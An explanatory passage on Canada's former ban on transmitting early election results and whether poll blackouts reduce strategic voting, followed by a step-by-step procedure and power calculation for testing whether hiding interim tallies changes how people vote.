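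Canada also prohibited anyone from transmitting election results to a district where people were still voting, under a rule that dated from 1938 and became section 329 of the Canada Elections Act. In 2000 Paul Bryan of British Columbia deliberately posted results from the Atlantic provinces online, and a court fined him $1,000. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban in 2007 by five votes to four, on the ground that all voters should have the same information. Parliament repealed the ban in June 2014, after the government called it unenforceable in the age of social media.

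Section 329 probably did little to reduce strategic voting. Canadians elect a local member by plurality, so a Vancouver voter considering abandoning her favourite candidate needs to know who can win in Vancouver. From Halifax results she can learn which party may govern, which could affect whether she votes or whom she wants to win, but not which local candidates are in contention. Staggered voting hours, introduced in 1996, had also limited the results available to late voters to fewer than a tenth of districts.

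A provincial court overturned Bryan's conviction in 2003, and an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2005. British Columbians could therefore lawfully hear eastern results in the 2004 election, but not in 2000 or 2006. Comparing late voters in those years may be a better test of whether the ban changed anything, though staggered voting hours would make any effect small.

Voters remember the last poll published before a blackout. If it put C 23.5 points behind B, C's supporters will still know two weeks later that C is far behind. A blackout could hide more when the second and third candidates are close and opinion is moving, because voters then need fresh figures to see which of them can win. Parties can still commission private polls, and a forged poll is less likely to be contradicted while publishing genuine ones is illegal.

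The evidence that such laws reduce strategic voting is therefore indirect at best. Laboratory participants who knew nothing about one another voted truthfully more often, but unlike voters in an election, they had not seen months of polls beforehand. The French reform shows that hiding a result can raise turnout, not that it reduces strategic voting.

### Auditing outside channels and testing secrecy

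An organiser can use the procedure below to find out whether hiding interim scores affects a particular vote. It takes some planning and requires more information than the totals.

1. Before the vote, list everything that could tell people who is in contention. This includes past results, polls, endorsements, chat groups, public records of who has voted, and anyone who can see ballots early.

2. Work out which facts each source supplies. For a poll, use the standard error formula. If it puts the third candidate three standard errors behind the second, plurality voters already have most of what they need. If it also shows who leads, approval voters do too.

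3. Decide by lottery which votes will have a visible tally and which a secret one. A committee or DAO that votes often can do this across similar proposals. In a single large vote, showing the tally to a random half of voters would be unfair, so try it in a non-binding ballot.

4. In both conditions, give a random sample of voters an anonymous questionnaire. Before they vote, ask for their true ranking and which two candidates they think are fighting for first place. Afterwards, ask how they voted, and keep the answers separate from the official ballots.

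5. Fix the main measure in advance. A good one is the share of people who voted for somebody else among those whose favourite was outside the top two by true first choices. Count abstentions and moves to the leader separately.

6. Check that the test is large enough. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in that share from 65 to 45 per cent, an organiser needs about 93 such people in each condition. If they make up 3/17 of the electorate, that means about 530 respondents per condition. A committee of seventeen would need at least 31 votes of each kind, and probably more, since the same people would keep reappearing.

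Comparing people's beliefs with their ballots then helps to show why secrecy worked or failed.

| Under secrecy, do people still name the same two contenders? | Do they vote strategically less often? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Outside channels replaced the tally |
| Yes | Yes | The tally influenced people in some way other than by showing who could win |
| No | Yes | Secrecy left people unsure who could win |
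| No | No | People switch for reasons unrelated to the odds, such as hardly minding which of two candidates wins |
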